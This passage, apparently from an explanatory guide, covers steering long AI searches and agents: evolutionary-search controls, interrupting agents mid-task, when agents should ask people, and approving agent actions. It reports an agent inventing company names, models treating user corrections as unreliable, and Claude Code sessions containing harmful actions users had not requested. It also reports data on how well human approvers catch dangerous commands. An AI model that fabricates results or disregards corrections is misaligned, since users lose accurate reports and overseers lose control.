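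A model is also unlikely to notice an accidental change. Napa and colleagues told four open-weight models that someone might have altered their reasoning, and the models detected alterations only modestly better than chance. Even when the models knew that a step was missing, they identified where it had been only a few per cent of the time. If the official deletes the wrong node, someone therefore has to be able to find the mistake in the record of edits.

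### Testing an edit

One new draft cannot show whether an edit worked, because the model might have written it anyway. *Project Ariadne* (2026) formalises a better test, which replaces one step, reruns the model from that point and lets all the later steps change. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) adds that the edit should have a known target answer, because otherwise a different answer may only mean that the edit confused the model.

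If the exact answer is known in advance, *LIFT* (2025) offers a cheaper measure:

influence of a step = log p(answer | original reasoning) − log p(answer | reasoning with that step changed)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the answer. A large positive value means that changing the step made the original answer much less likely. This measure requires access to the model's probabilities. It works better for a sum than for a notice, because a notice can be worded correctly in many ways.

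For the notice, the city can count drafts instead:

1. Before generating anything, the official writes down what the edit should change. Here, each draft should explain how to leave without a car.
2. The model writes 20 drafts from the original node and 20 from the edited one, with the same prompt and settings.
3. It writes another 20 from a node that rewords the original without changing its meaning. These show how much the wording alone matters.
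4. Someone who doesn't know which node each draft came from counts those that explain how to leave without a car.

If the counts are 4 for the original node, 5 for the reworded one and 15 for the edited one, the edit clearly works. If the edited node gives only 7, the difference from 4 could easily be chance, and the official should try an earlier node or one of the model's own sentences. The official could also add "some households have no car" to the prompt without editing the tree. If that gives 19 out of 20, the fact belongs in the prompt, and the tree was useful mainly because it showed the official that the fact was missing.

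## Changing direction while a long search is running

Testing an edit on 20 drafts takes minutes, but other searches run for hours or days, and nobody watches them the whole time. Suppose the city has a research agent collect flood notices from other towns over a weekend, while an evolutionary search uses them to write new drafts. On Monday the official finds 200 drafts and a long report, and has to decide whether to redirect the search, combine two drafts, prune a branch or let everything run.

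People who return to a long run spend a lot of time working out what happened. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers whose agents ran for under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. Most typically needed an hour or more to make sense of the results. The decisions that shaped a result were hard to find. In one imagined example, an agent has dropped four of six model families and chosen a scoring threshold that rejects partly correct answers. A researcher who doesn't know about the threshold won't ask about it, so a summary or a chat with the agent only partly helps.

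Atlas shows the run as a tree of the directions that the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, along with the agent's reasons. In a study, 14 researchers reported that they understood the agent's decisions better with Atlas than with a standard chat workspace, and that the work was less demanding. On Monday morning, the official might find a ruled-out direction most useful, such as "advice for people without a car", which the agent dropped because it found only two examples.

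### Four controls on a running evolution

Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, present a system that gives an expert four controls over an evolutionary search while it runs.

| Control | Stage it alters | What happens | On the flood notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Parent selection and writing | The expert picks one parent and writes advice, which goes into the model's prompt | "Develop B, but say what to do without a car" |
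| Merge | Parent selection and writing | The expert picks two parents, and the model combines them | A's figures go into B's story |
| Ban | The stored population | The program stays on screen but can't become a parent again | The official bans a draft full of jargon |
| Pacing | The whole loop | Auto runs freely, Wait pauses between generations, and Manual makes one program at a time | Auto over the weekend, Wait on Monday morning |

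None of these controls changes a score, so if the evaluator scores checklists too low, the search can still pass over one that the official requested. A ban also applies to only one program, so stopping a whole family of programs may take several bans.

EvoMaestro also adds a stage after scoring to flag any program that scores at least 15% higher than its parent. The flag highlights the program on screen but doesn't affect which parents the search selects. A percentage threshold favours programs with weak parents. For example, a gain of 0.10 triggers a flag for a checklist that starts at 0.50 (a 20% rise) but not for a story that starts at 0.75 (13%). This bias helps an expert notice a promising new idea early in the search. Later, when most parents are good, the expert should probably lower the threshold, which the system allows.

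For a merge, EvoMaestro recommends five partners, which it ranks by

λ × dissimilarity + (1 − λ) × quality

It first rescales both measures so that the lowest value among the candidates becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The expert can adjust λ, which starts at 0.6. Dissimilarity normally compares the model's own explanations of its changes, because two programs can share an idea and have very different code. Suppose the official wants a partner for story B. With invented dissimilarities, and leaving out small bonuses for programs from other subpopulations or from the archive, the ranking is:

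| Candidate | Score | Dissimilarity to B | Ranking value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, figures first | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| C, questions and answers | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| D, checklist | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Another story | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The weakest draft ranks above a second story almost as good as B, because merging two similar stories would add little. The formula doesn't measure whether two ideas fit together, so the expert still has to read both.

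Liang and colleagues designed the display after interviewing eight engineers and researchers who had explored the web interface of ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. One complained, "there is lots of information, but none of it helps me understand". EvoMaestro therefore starts with an overview in which each generation forms a ring around the first programs. It shows explanations and code only when the expert selects a program. An earlier design used an ordinary top-down tree, which became hard to read beyond about 50 programs.

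### Seven days of steering

The longest test used a problem adapted from a programming contest. Each program had at most 50 seconds to route traffic through a large computing cluster connected by optical switches. The score penalized both congestion and moving the switches. The operator, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science, spent about 16 hours on the test over seven days.

| Step | Best score |
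|---|---|
| 92 programs with no intervention | 44k |
| Suggest: keep searching until just before the 50-second limit | 44.5k |
| Merge: combine the 44k program with an older one that used a different method | 45.0k |
| More steering and automatic running, to over 200 programs in total | 45.8k |

The first hint came from checking a model's summary against the records. According to the summary, programs with a built-in time limit had mostly failed, while successful ones adjusted how many attempts they made. The operator wondered whether the best programs were using all the time they were allowed, and the test results showed that the slowest had finished in 20 seconds. The hint could have gone into the task description on the first day, but nobody knew then that the search needed it.

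The operator also banned a program whose family kept growing more complex for little gain. Between interventions, the operator set a budget, such as 20 new programs, and let the search run. As the week went on, the operator intervened less often and spent more time watching.

These gains are small. The suggestion raised the score by about 1%, and the merged program beat the 44k program by about 2%. Neither gain would have triggered the default flag. The final score was 4% above the best automatic result, but Liang and colleagues report no matched run that continued from the first 92 programs without steering, and another hundred automatic programs might have produced some or all of that 4%. The best program was number 144, and the more than 50 programs after it brought no improvement.

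The operator was a co-author who had helped shape the design and was strongly motivated to make it work, so Liang and colleagues use the demonstration only to illustrate how an expert might steer a long run. The demonstration took about five minutes of the operator's time per program, which few city officials could spare.

### What other users thought

Liang and colleagues then had 12 people use both EvoMaestro and ShinkaEvolve's interface, with a different optimisation task for each. Participants spent 15 minutes studying a population of about 50 programs and 10 minutes intervening. All ratings are on seven-point scales.

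| Measure | ShinkaEvolve | EvoMaestro |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability, mean | 4.65 | 6.20 |
| Usability, mean | 4.61 | 6.31 |
| Workload, median (lower is better) | 4.25 | 3.08 |

The differences were significant on all eight questions about understanding and usability, and on overall workload. Frustration fell the most, from a median of 4 to 2. But participants using ShinkaEvolve could only write down the changes they wanted, which may have been frustrating in itself. Participants' ratings of their own effort and success did not differ significantly between the two systems.

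The study is good evidence that people found the population easier to understand, but it didn't compare the quality of the resulting programs, so it doesn't show that their interventions improved the search. Three of the 12 participants had also been in the design interviews, and nobody tested the display with thousands of programs.

### Agents that keep answering the old question

A change of direction also works only if the model acts on it. In *STEERSEARCH*, Thakur, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a fault they call answer-target anchoring, in which an agent finds the evidence for a new question but still answers an earlier one. For example, a user asks which team Louis Dunbar played for, and the agent finds the answer, the Harlem Globetrotters. The user then asks how many countries the team has played in. An agent with this fault may look up the number and still answer "the Harlem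 Globetrotters".

Their method, SteerSearch, uses reinforcement learning to train models on interrupted searches:

1. The model receives a question and alternates between reasoning and searching Wikipedia.
2. After a random number of turns, up to five, the training program adds the user's next question. The earlier searches and their results stay in the model's input.
3. If the model has already given an answer, the program deletes it before adding the new question.
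4. The reward depends on the answer to the last question.

Of the 40,000 training examples, 24,000 had interruptions and the rest were ordinary questions. One version adds a second reward, which measures whether the model's reasoning has moved towards the new question:

similarity(reasoning, all questions so far) − similarity(reasoning, questions before the interruption)

A positive value means that the reasoning is closer in meaning to the updated request than to the old one.

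For the test, GPT-5.4 turned each of 22,518 questions into a series of two to five user messages, which arrived while the model being tested was searching. Only an exact match with the final answer counted. Search-R1, the comparison method, trains the same models on uninterrupted questions.

| Model | Search-R1 | SteerSearch | SteerSearch with the second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 11.1% | 31.3% | 39.6% |
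| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 36.6% | 44.6% | 45.1% |

The training did not reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. In about 200 conversations written by people, it raised the share of answers that a model judge accepted from 11.9% to 25.9% for the smaller model and from 6.4% to 30.2% for the larger one.

The timing of the messages seems to explain only part of the difficulty. When the Search-R1 models received all the messages at once, they scored 16.5% and 34.3%, fairly close to their scores with interruptions. A series of related questions may be enough to confuse a small model about which one to answer. At 14 billion parameters, Search-R1 reached 35.0% and SteerSearch 43.6%, so size considerably improved the untrained behaviour. Today's leading agents are much larger and may answer the wrong question less often, but the city can easily check whether an agent has answered the latest request.

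Another experiment suggests that after a change of direction, the official should remove the agent's finished answer to the old question or clearly label it as out of date. When the training program kept old reasoning but deleted old answers, accuracy fell by 1 to 2 percentage points. When it kept both, accuracy fell by 2.8 points for the smaller model and 7.5 for the larger.

Models can also treat a correction as unreliable. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) changed details of mathematics and programming problems while open-weight models were reasoning about them. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the change came late. When it came 30% of the way through, in about 80% of the resulting errors the model treated the update as unreliable and kept to the original problem. Adding a short note, written as if by the model, confirming that the update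 came from the user solved this on the easier mathematics problems and helped on the harder ones.

When asked to hurry on hard problems, some models stopped reasoning almost at once, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. An official short of time should probably ask for less, such as one notice instead of three, rather than for a faster answer.

An agent may also accept a change without carrying it through. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted web agents 60% of the way through their tasks. One agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user said the trip should start from Randyland. The agent left the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the wrong route. Most successful changes took effect quickly. With Claude Opus 4.5, about 50% of tasks with an added requirement succeeded within ten actions of the message,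 and only 55% within 30. If the first ten or so actions don't reflect the change, it makes sense to stop the agent and repeat the request.

### Redirecting a research agent and tracing its evidence

The official has to see what a research agent is doing to correct it in time. In *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that a user can stop at any point and redirect with an ordinary message. The screen has three linked views: a running account of the work, a graph of which steps used which earlier results, and the full text of each result. Clicking a step in one view shows it in the others. A user can also quote a passage from an earlier result in a message.

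To trace a claim, the user selects the text and clicks a button. Another agent then looks for support in the results used in the step that produced the text, then in the results behind those, until it reaches the original source.

Pan and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, a recruiter who wants the profiles of Chinese founders in the latest group of companies at Y Combinator, a start-up programme. She traces one name to a search page and a website that tracks company launches. Suspecting that the agent is searching haphazardly, she stops it and tells it to look for a complete list of the companies first, which it finds. Later she sees a run of "file not found" errors, checks the list and discovers that the agent has been inventing company names. She stops it again, quotes the real list and tells the agent to follow it in order.

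Alice's first message changes the strategy, and she could send it because she knew such lists usually exist. Her second corrects a factual error that anyone could have found by comparing the names with the list. She might have missed both problems in the final report, because a list of real founders can look complete even when it leaves out half of them.

Fifteen frequent users of research agents tried the system and rated it 4.80 out of 5 for showing what the agent was doing and 4.40 for flexible steering. One participant traced a job advert to a small forum for people studying abroad and found more useful leads there. But the study had no comparison system, and Pan and colleagues ran their accuracy benchmarks without user intervention, so neither test shows that steering improved the results.

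Some participants wanted to delete or edit earlier material, which would also help with the outdated answers that caused problems in SteerSearch. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) partly allows this. It writes the agent's plan into a document, and the user can pause the agent, edit the plan and resume. On Monday, the official could delete "look for notices with a high reading-ease score" from such a plan instead of asking the agent to drop it.

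### What to keep when the goal changes

Restarting after every change wastes valid work, while keeping everything leaves old assumptions in the result. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, divides changes into additions, retractions and revisions, and decides for each earlier result whether to keep, patch or discard it. Applied to the flood notice, this gives:

| Change | Keep | Patch | Discard |
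|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: "also say where to take pets" | The collected notices, map checks and drafts | The best drafts, by adding a sentence | Total scores, since the judge has not checked the new requirement |
| Retraction: "it no longer has to fit on one page" | The facts and drafts | Scores, by removing the length penalty | Nothing, and drafts rejected only for length can return |
| Revision: "it is for the campsite, not for households" | The flood map and the flood line's number | The search for other towns' notices, by adding campsites | Drafts for households, their scores and the official's comparisons of them |

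A revision can make a result out of date even if the instruction behind that result hasn't changed. In Chowdhury's example, an agent has filtered hotels by location and then by rating. If the user then asks for hotels near the airport instead, the rating filter still has the right setting, but the agent applied it to the wrong hotels. When GPT-4o decided separately whether to keep each result, it sometimes kept outdated ones and often discarded valid ones. It did much better when it only had to identify the type of change and a program worked out which results the change affected.

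On a set of travel-planning tasks, a program following these rules produced correct results at 43% lower cost than restarting. The method needs a record of what each result depends on, so the city should store the aim, sources and assumptions behind each draft. Chowdhury used artificial changes, and real ones can be harder to classify. The judge sometimes classified "that's more than I need" as a change of preference when the user only wanted less detail.

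Keeping the results may matter more than keeping the conversation history. In 120 runs with GPT-5, agents that kept both their earlier work and the full history after a change succeeded 11% of the time, no better than after a restart. Agents that kept the work but received a short statement of what was done and what remained, instead of the history, succeeded 52% of the time. The official could write such a statement in five minutes: "We have 40 notices from other towns and a checked list of streets. We now need a notice for the campsite."

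Some messages shouldn't change the search. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a research agent trained to handle progress queries and unrelated side questions as well as new facts and changed priorities. If the official asks on Sunday how many notices the agent has found, it should answer without changing its plan.

### Undoing a bad intervention

Deleting or banning the official's suggested draft may not remove its influence from an evolutionary search. If the draft scored well, the search has probably used it as a parent, and merging may have spread its ideas to dozens of other drafts, which remain in the search.

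A saved copy of the whole search is therefore safer than an undo button for single drafts. It should include the population, the scores, the aim, the official's comparisons and any bans. After restoring this copy, the official can bring back any good drafts from the abandoned run, as long as they don't descend from the suggestion, and have the judge score them again.

An agent that changes files or uses online services needs more than a saved population. *Planarian* (Paverd, 2026) provides a snapshot that saves the agent's working environment, a rollback that returns to it, and a fork that starts several separate runs from the same point. For changes on remote services, the system records actions that would reverse them, such as cancelling a booking. Some actions, such as texting 8,000 households, cannot be reversed, so the city still needs its veto before each one.

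An agent that returns to an earlier state can also repeat the same mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment but keeps a memory of the failed attempt, and *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) also carries a lesson back to the earlier state. For the notice, one sentence would be enough: "We tried opening with last year's damage, and every later draft became more frightening."

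### A procedure for a check-in

1. Before leaving, set a budget, such as 20 new drafts or one night, and save a copy of the search. Auto pacing is suitable only if the search can't send anything or change anything outside its own workspace.

2. On returning, look at when the best score last rose and which directions the search has dropped. Then read the top three drafts and one flagged draft from a weaker branch. Trace at least one important claim to its source, because a model's summary of the run may be wrong.

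3. Choose one action. Redirect if there is a specific fault or a missing fact, and combine if two good drafts have different strengths. Prune if several attempts at an idea have failed for the same reason. Otherwise, wait. If each new draft has a 2% chance of beating the best one, 20 drafts in a row will bring no improvement 67% of the time, so a quiet night means little. After 150 drafts without improvement, that chance is down to 5%, and it is reasonable to look for a new direction.

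4. If the goal has changed, decide whether the change is an addition, a retraction or a revision before touching any drafts. Update the aim and the judge's criteria together, remove or relabel old answers, and give the agent a short statement of what is done and what remains.

5. Save another copy, make the change and write down the reason for it, as with a restart. Making one change at a time also makes it easier to tell which one helped.

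6. Switch to Wait and look at the agent's first ten actions or the first few drafts. They should show that the change has reached the work itself, including any forms, plans and fact sheets that the agent is using.

7. If the change is important, run the saved copy without it for the same number of drafts. Someone who doesn't know which run is which then compares the best results. If the unsteered run wins, continue from there and add a note about what went wrong. If the steered run wins, return to Auto until the next check-in.

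## Deciding when to ask a person and what to leave automatic

The official decides when to check in on a search. Between check-ins, the system meets choices that its instructions don't settle, and it can either ask the official or continue with its best guess. Asking about every choice could take the official as much work as writing the notice by hand, but a system that never asks may work all weekend on drafts for the wrong readers. Because the official's attention is limited, it helps to ask only when the answer would save more work than the question takes.

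### What an answer is worth

Suppose the system estimates a 60% chance that the official wants branch B and a 40% chance that the official wants A. Developing the wrong branch wastes 30 minutes, and asking the official takes 5. If the system goes ahead with B, it wastes 0.4 × 30 = 12 minutes on average. A perfect answer saves all 12, for a net gain of 7 minutes.

Real answers are less reliable, because the official has read only the openings and may pick a branch that later turns out badly. If the answer is right 80% of the time, following it still wastes 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes on average. Asking then saves 6 minutes and takes 5, so it is barely worthwhile. If the answer is right less than about 77% of the time, the system should go ahead with B without asking.

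Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have an agent make this calculation for several possible questions:

net value of a question = expected value of the best choice after the answer − value of the best choice now − cost of asking

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts as soon as no question has a positive one. A question is worth nothing if every possible answer would lead to the same choice. The table shows how often that happens in the example (times are in minutes):

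| Chance that B is right | Waste if B is wrong | Saved by a perfect answer | Saved by an answer that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| 60% | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 80% | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| 90% | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| 90% | 180 | 18 | 0 |

Many systems ask a person whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. This rule treats both 90% rows the same, although a perfect answer is worth spending 5 minutes to get in only one of them. In that row, a mistake wastes three hours, so it makes sense to ask someone who knows the answer, but not someone who is right only 80% of the time, because the system is already more reliable than that.

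Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. An adapted version did less well in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026). On three GPT models with a fixed limit on questions, it chose less useful questions than an agent that was only told the limit, and earned 4.6 fewer points out of 100 at equal cost. The rule's arithmetic is sound, but it relies on probabilities supplied by the model, which may be poor. The city could log a few dozen of these estimates and count how often the branch given 60% turned out to be right.

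The example also treats a minute of the official's time as equal to a minute of search time. If the official's time is weighted twice as heavily, the question counts as 10 minutes of search time, and only the near-perfect answer is worth asking for.

Asking is less useful when a wrong choice is easy to correct. If the official can glance at B's first new draft and switch, a wrong choice wastes perhaps 10 minutes, and even a perfect answer saves only 4. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes possible corrections into account. When simulated users could easily correct a wrong answer, the agent often found no benefit in asking first. On household tasks where it could not rely on corrections, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask satisfied 44% and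 needed about five times as many questions. An agent that always asked also did worse, by about 6 points.

### How judging wears people out

The cost of a question doesn't stay at 5 minutes. *QUIVER* (2026) describes an evolutionary search in which each complex question costs more than the last:

cost = c₀ × (1 + αn)

Here c₀ is the time counted for the first question, n is the number already answered, and α measures how quickly the person tires. With c₀ = 5 minutes and α = 0.05, the fifth question counts as 6 minutes, so an answer that is right 80% of the time no longer brings any gain. Perfect answers would still be worthwhile for the first 28 questions. In a synthetic test, raising α from 0 to 0.15 reduced the number of questions from 159 to 70, while the search's average shortfall from the best result rose gradually from 0 to 0.14.

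Fatigue has limited interactive evolution from the start. *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user fatigue in IEC* (Pallez, Collard and colleagues, 2008) puts a typical session at about 20 candidates per generation and about 20 generations, or 400 judgements. People can judge a picture in seconds, but judging 400 flood notices at a minute each would take nearly seven hours. The paper also lists slowness and inconsistent ratings among the method's problems.

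The simplest remedy is to show the person fewer items. If they read four drafts per round, as in the apartment experiment, 20 rounds require 80 readings instead of 400. But they then never see most of the drafts the search produces, so something else has to score the rest.

A preference model can do that between the person's choices. After the official's two clicks, the fitted model gave B a 71% chance of beating A. At that probability, developing B wastes 8.7 minutes on average. Asking the official again would save only 2.7 of those minutes if the answer is right 80% of the time, so the model can settle this choice. Sfikas and colleagues warn that such models make the person's control less immediate and may follow the latest choices too closely or too loosely. The official should still answer an occasional question when the predicted probability is high, since the model's mistakes may otherwise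 go unnoticed.

*User-System Cooperative Evolutionary Computation (CEUS)* adds that predicting ratings requires a certain amount of data. Its method lets the user change how much of the search to leave to the system during the run. An official could judge most drafts on the first day, when the preference model has few ratings to learn from, and only the leading drafts later.

Sharing the work also reduces the load on each person. Twenty residents could make 400 judgements by doing 20 each, but the city should first give them all the same few pairs to see whether they agree.

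Pallez and colleagues proposed replacing explicit ratings with eye tracking, scoring each candidate by how long and how often the user looked at it. They expected this to at least double the number of generations a person could manage. However, they only simulated the tracker, by having users move a mouse to wherever they were looking, and they reported no quantitative results. The method is also flawed for the flood notice, because readers may look longest at the drowned car even if they don't prefer that version.

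A model can also replace the person completely. In Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, a small vision-language model chose between pairs of virtual soft robots according to words such as "adorably" and "weirdly". Each run had 30 robots and 50 generations, or about 1,500 choices, with each pair shown in both orders. In a smaller experiment with human judges, people's individual choices only partly matched the model's, but the robots that evolved were broadly similar to those the model had selected. The human judges also reported noticeable fatigue.

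When the model made the choices, "adorably" led to creatures that walked on legs in three of five runs and to bouncing blobs in the other two. If a city left all the judging to a model, "clear without being alarming" might also produce different kinds of notices from run to run. An official could prevent this by making a few early choices and leaving the rest to the model.

### Spending a small allowance of questions

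Zhang and colleagues tested agents that could ask only one, two or three questions per task. Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, handled customer-service and shopping requests from simulated users. The users had preferences that they revealed only when asked.

The researchers counted each question as one unit of attention, then added up to one unit if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking. The table compares each limit with unlimited questions.

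| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Reward lost, out of 100 | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

The paper also reports that the agents kept 86% to 94% of their total reward, but this makes the limits look better than they are, because agents earned much of that reward without asking anything. Whether the saved attention is worth the lost reward depends on the user. A limit of three is better for someone who would give up more than about two points of reward to avoid one unit of attention.

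Pointless questions seem to tire people more than long ones. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, and in 75% of their clear answers they picked the conversation with the higher attention cost as more tiring. The usefulness of the questions alone predicted their answers almost as well (74%), while the length of the questions did little better than chance (57%). An official will probably mind a long question about residents without cars less than a short one asking for a phone number already in the brief.

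To avoid such questions, the researchers had the model check each proposed question against a record of the user's exact replies and what the agent had already found. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13%. It removed 20% of the least useful questions and only 5% of the most useful ones. Without the record, the same check made the results slightly worse. Hippo's rule of skipping questions that closely resemble earlier ones serves the same purpose.

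Models differ widely in how well they ask questions. On telephone-support tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A model that asks well should therefore be allowed more questions. The program has to enforce the limit, because telling models to ask sparingly reduced the demand on people's attention by only 16%.

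Asking few questions isn't always a good sign, however. On the shopping tasks, even agents with no limit on questions learned only 31% of the requirements users hadn't mentioned. The simulated users never got bored or gave up, so real people might prefer tighter limits.

The budget becomes harder to manage if the city runs one agent for households, another for the campsite and a third for schools, all with questions for the same official. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that can each search the records, ask the person or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If p is the chance that the records contain the answer, and α is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

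pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With both p and α at 0.5, the chance that the next try succeeds starts at 25% and falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two. An agent looking for the city's policy on pets in shelters should probably try once or twice and then ask a person.

An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner, since the official can reply while the work continues. If it finds the answer first, it should withdraw the question. Wang and colleagues also prove that no rule that ranks each task on its own always gives the best order for answering the waiting questions. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 small synthetic cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the system knows p and α, which a city would have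 to guess. Even so, a single list of questions in order of urgency would be better than three agents interrupting separately.

### Questions during a research run

A research agent has more opportunities to go wrong than a shopping assistant, because a misunderstanding in the plan affects every later search. *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang et al., 2026) measures how much asking the user questions helps. It uses 100 detailed research requests, half in Chinese and half in English, each with a finished report. A model shortened the requests by 10% to 90%, removing some of what the user wanted.

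Each agent did every task twice, once without asking questions and once with up to one turn of questions during planning, three during research and one during writing. A turn could contain one or two questions. GPT-5.1 played the user and answered from the finished report, but was told to give only general guidance. The score out of 100 averages five measures of how closely the agent's report matched the finished one in meaning and coverage.

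| Model | Score without questions | Score with questions | Turns used, out of 5 | Change in computing cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.59 | 78.97 | 1.32 | +$0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.45 | 79.89 | 3.41 | +$0.359 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.51 | 80.47 | 1.93 | +$1.233 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.55 | 75.52 | 1.08 | +$0.083 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.81 | 65.78 | 4.62 | +$0.005 |
| Qwen3-235B | 63.96 | 69.67 | 3.10 | −$0.006 |
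| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.35 | 78.64 | 2.70 | +$0.039 |

All seven models improved, by an average of 6.39 points, though newer models have since replaced them. Asking questions raised the score in 74.4% of cases and lowered it in 19.9%, so a reply can also mislead an agent. More turns did not reliably lead to larger gains. Grok gained about 8 points from roughly one turn, while Qwen gained under 6 from three.

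For most models, the person's time probably costs much more than the computing. Replies on the English tasks averaged 103 to 127 tokens, or roughly 80 to 95 words, and a person might well need five minutes to read the questions and write that much. At that rate, a person would spend about 23 minutes per report answering Llama's questions and about 5 answering Grok's.

As in the decision-tree experiment, the simulated user already had a complete written aim, and the scores don't measure whether the reports were accurate. In a small check, two people answered Gemini's questions on 10 tasks. The score rose from 71.25 to 76.76, compared with 78.42 for the simulated user, which suggests the simulation exaggerates the benefit somewhat.

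Questions asked during planning raised scores the most per turn. On 30 of the tasks, Llama scored 53.49 without questions, 62.31 with its one planning turn and 63.23 with the full allowance. Gemini scored 73.71 without questions, 75.78 with planning questions alone and 78.39 with the full allowance. Planning therefore gave Gemini a little under half of the full gain, but this was still slightly more than it gained from three turns during research.

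Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested timing more directly. They removed one piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it at a fixed point in the run. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require software tools.

| When the information arrived | The goal was missing | An input was missing |
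|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Information about the goal loses most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through a task. The researchers conclude that information about inputs, such as which data to use, stays useful until about halfway, though on these tasks it had also lost most of its benefit by 30%. The samples were small, with 5 to 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information. Information about rules and limits may stay useful longer. On code repairs, learning about a missing rule 90% of the way through still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68.

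When the decision to ask was left to the models, their questions often came too late. In 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked in 52, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The city should therefore require the agent to ask about readers and purpose before a weekend run starts, and allow it one or two later questions about conflicts it finds in the sources.

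### Approving an agent's actions

An agent may also stop to ask permission, for instance to delete a file or run a command. The person then has to judge whether the action is safe, often dozens of times in a session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has long worked this way by default. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would take over most of these approvals for many users, and published its evidence in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

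Anthropic ran the main test with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a special environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

People caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check caught 937, or 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

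| | Person blocked it | Person approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Check allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

If people and the check had both reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have caught 943, only six more than the check caught alone. People also became less careful as a session went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

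Developers protecting their own work might do better than the testers, who had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic also sells the product, so it benefits if the automated check looks good. It reports a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

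Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Plans arrive less often, describe the work in terms users understand, and can be wrong just because the user wants something else. Similarly, an official may approve 50 requests to open web pages without reading them, but object to a plan that collects notices only from coastal towns.

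An earlier study of real use, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users of Claude Code approve its actions automatically more often but also interrupt it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones, where a turn is the work done between one user message and the next.

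Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same figures that experienced users don't step in much more often. Both readings are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but over 90% of turns still ran without one. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and the study doesn't show whether their interruptions prevented any harm.

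The agent's own stops are part of this supervision. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped, it offered a choice between approaches about 35% of the time and asked for approval before an action 11% of the time.

### Arguments for people and for automation

Responsibility is one reason to keep a person involved. If 8,000 households receive a notice that calls Mill Lane safe, they will want to know who approved it, and the council can't say that the model did. But an official who clicks through 200 prompts in an afternoon has too little time to read them, and so takes on the blame for a mistake without much chance of preventing it.

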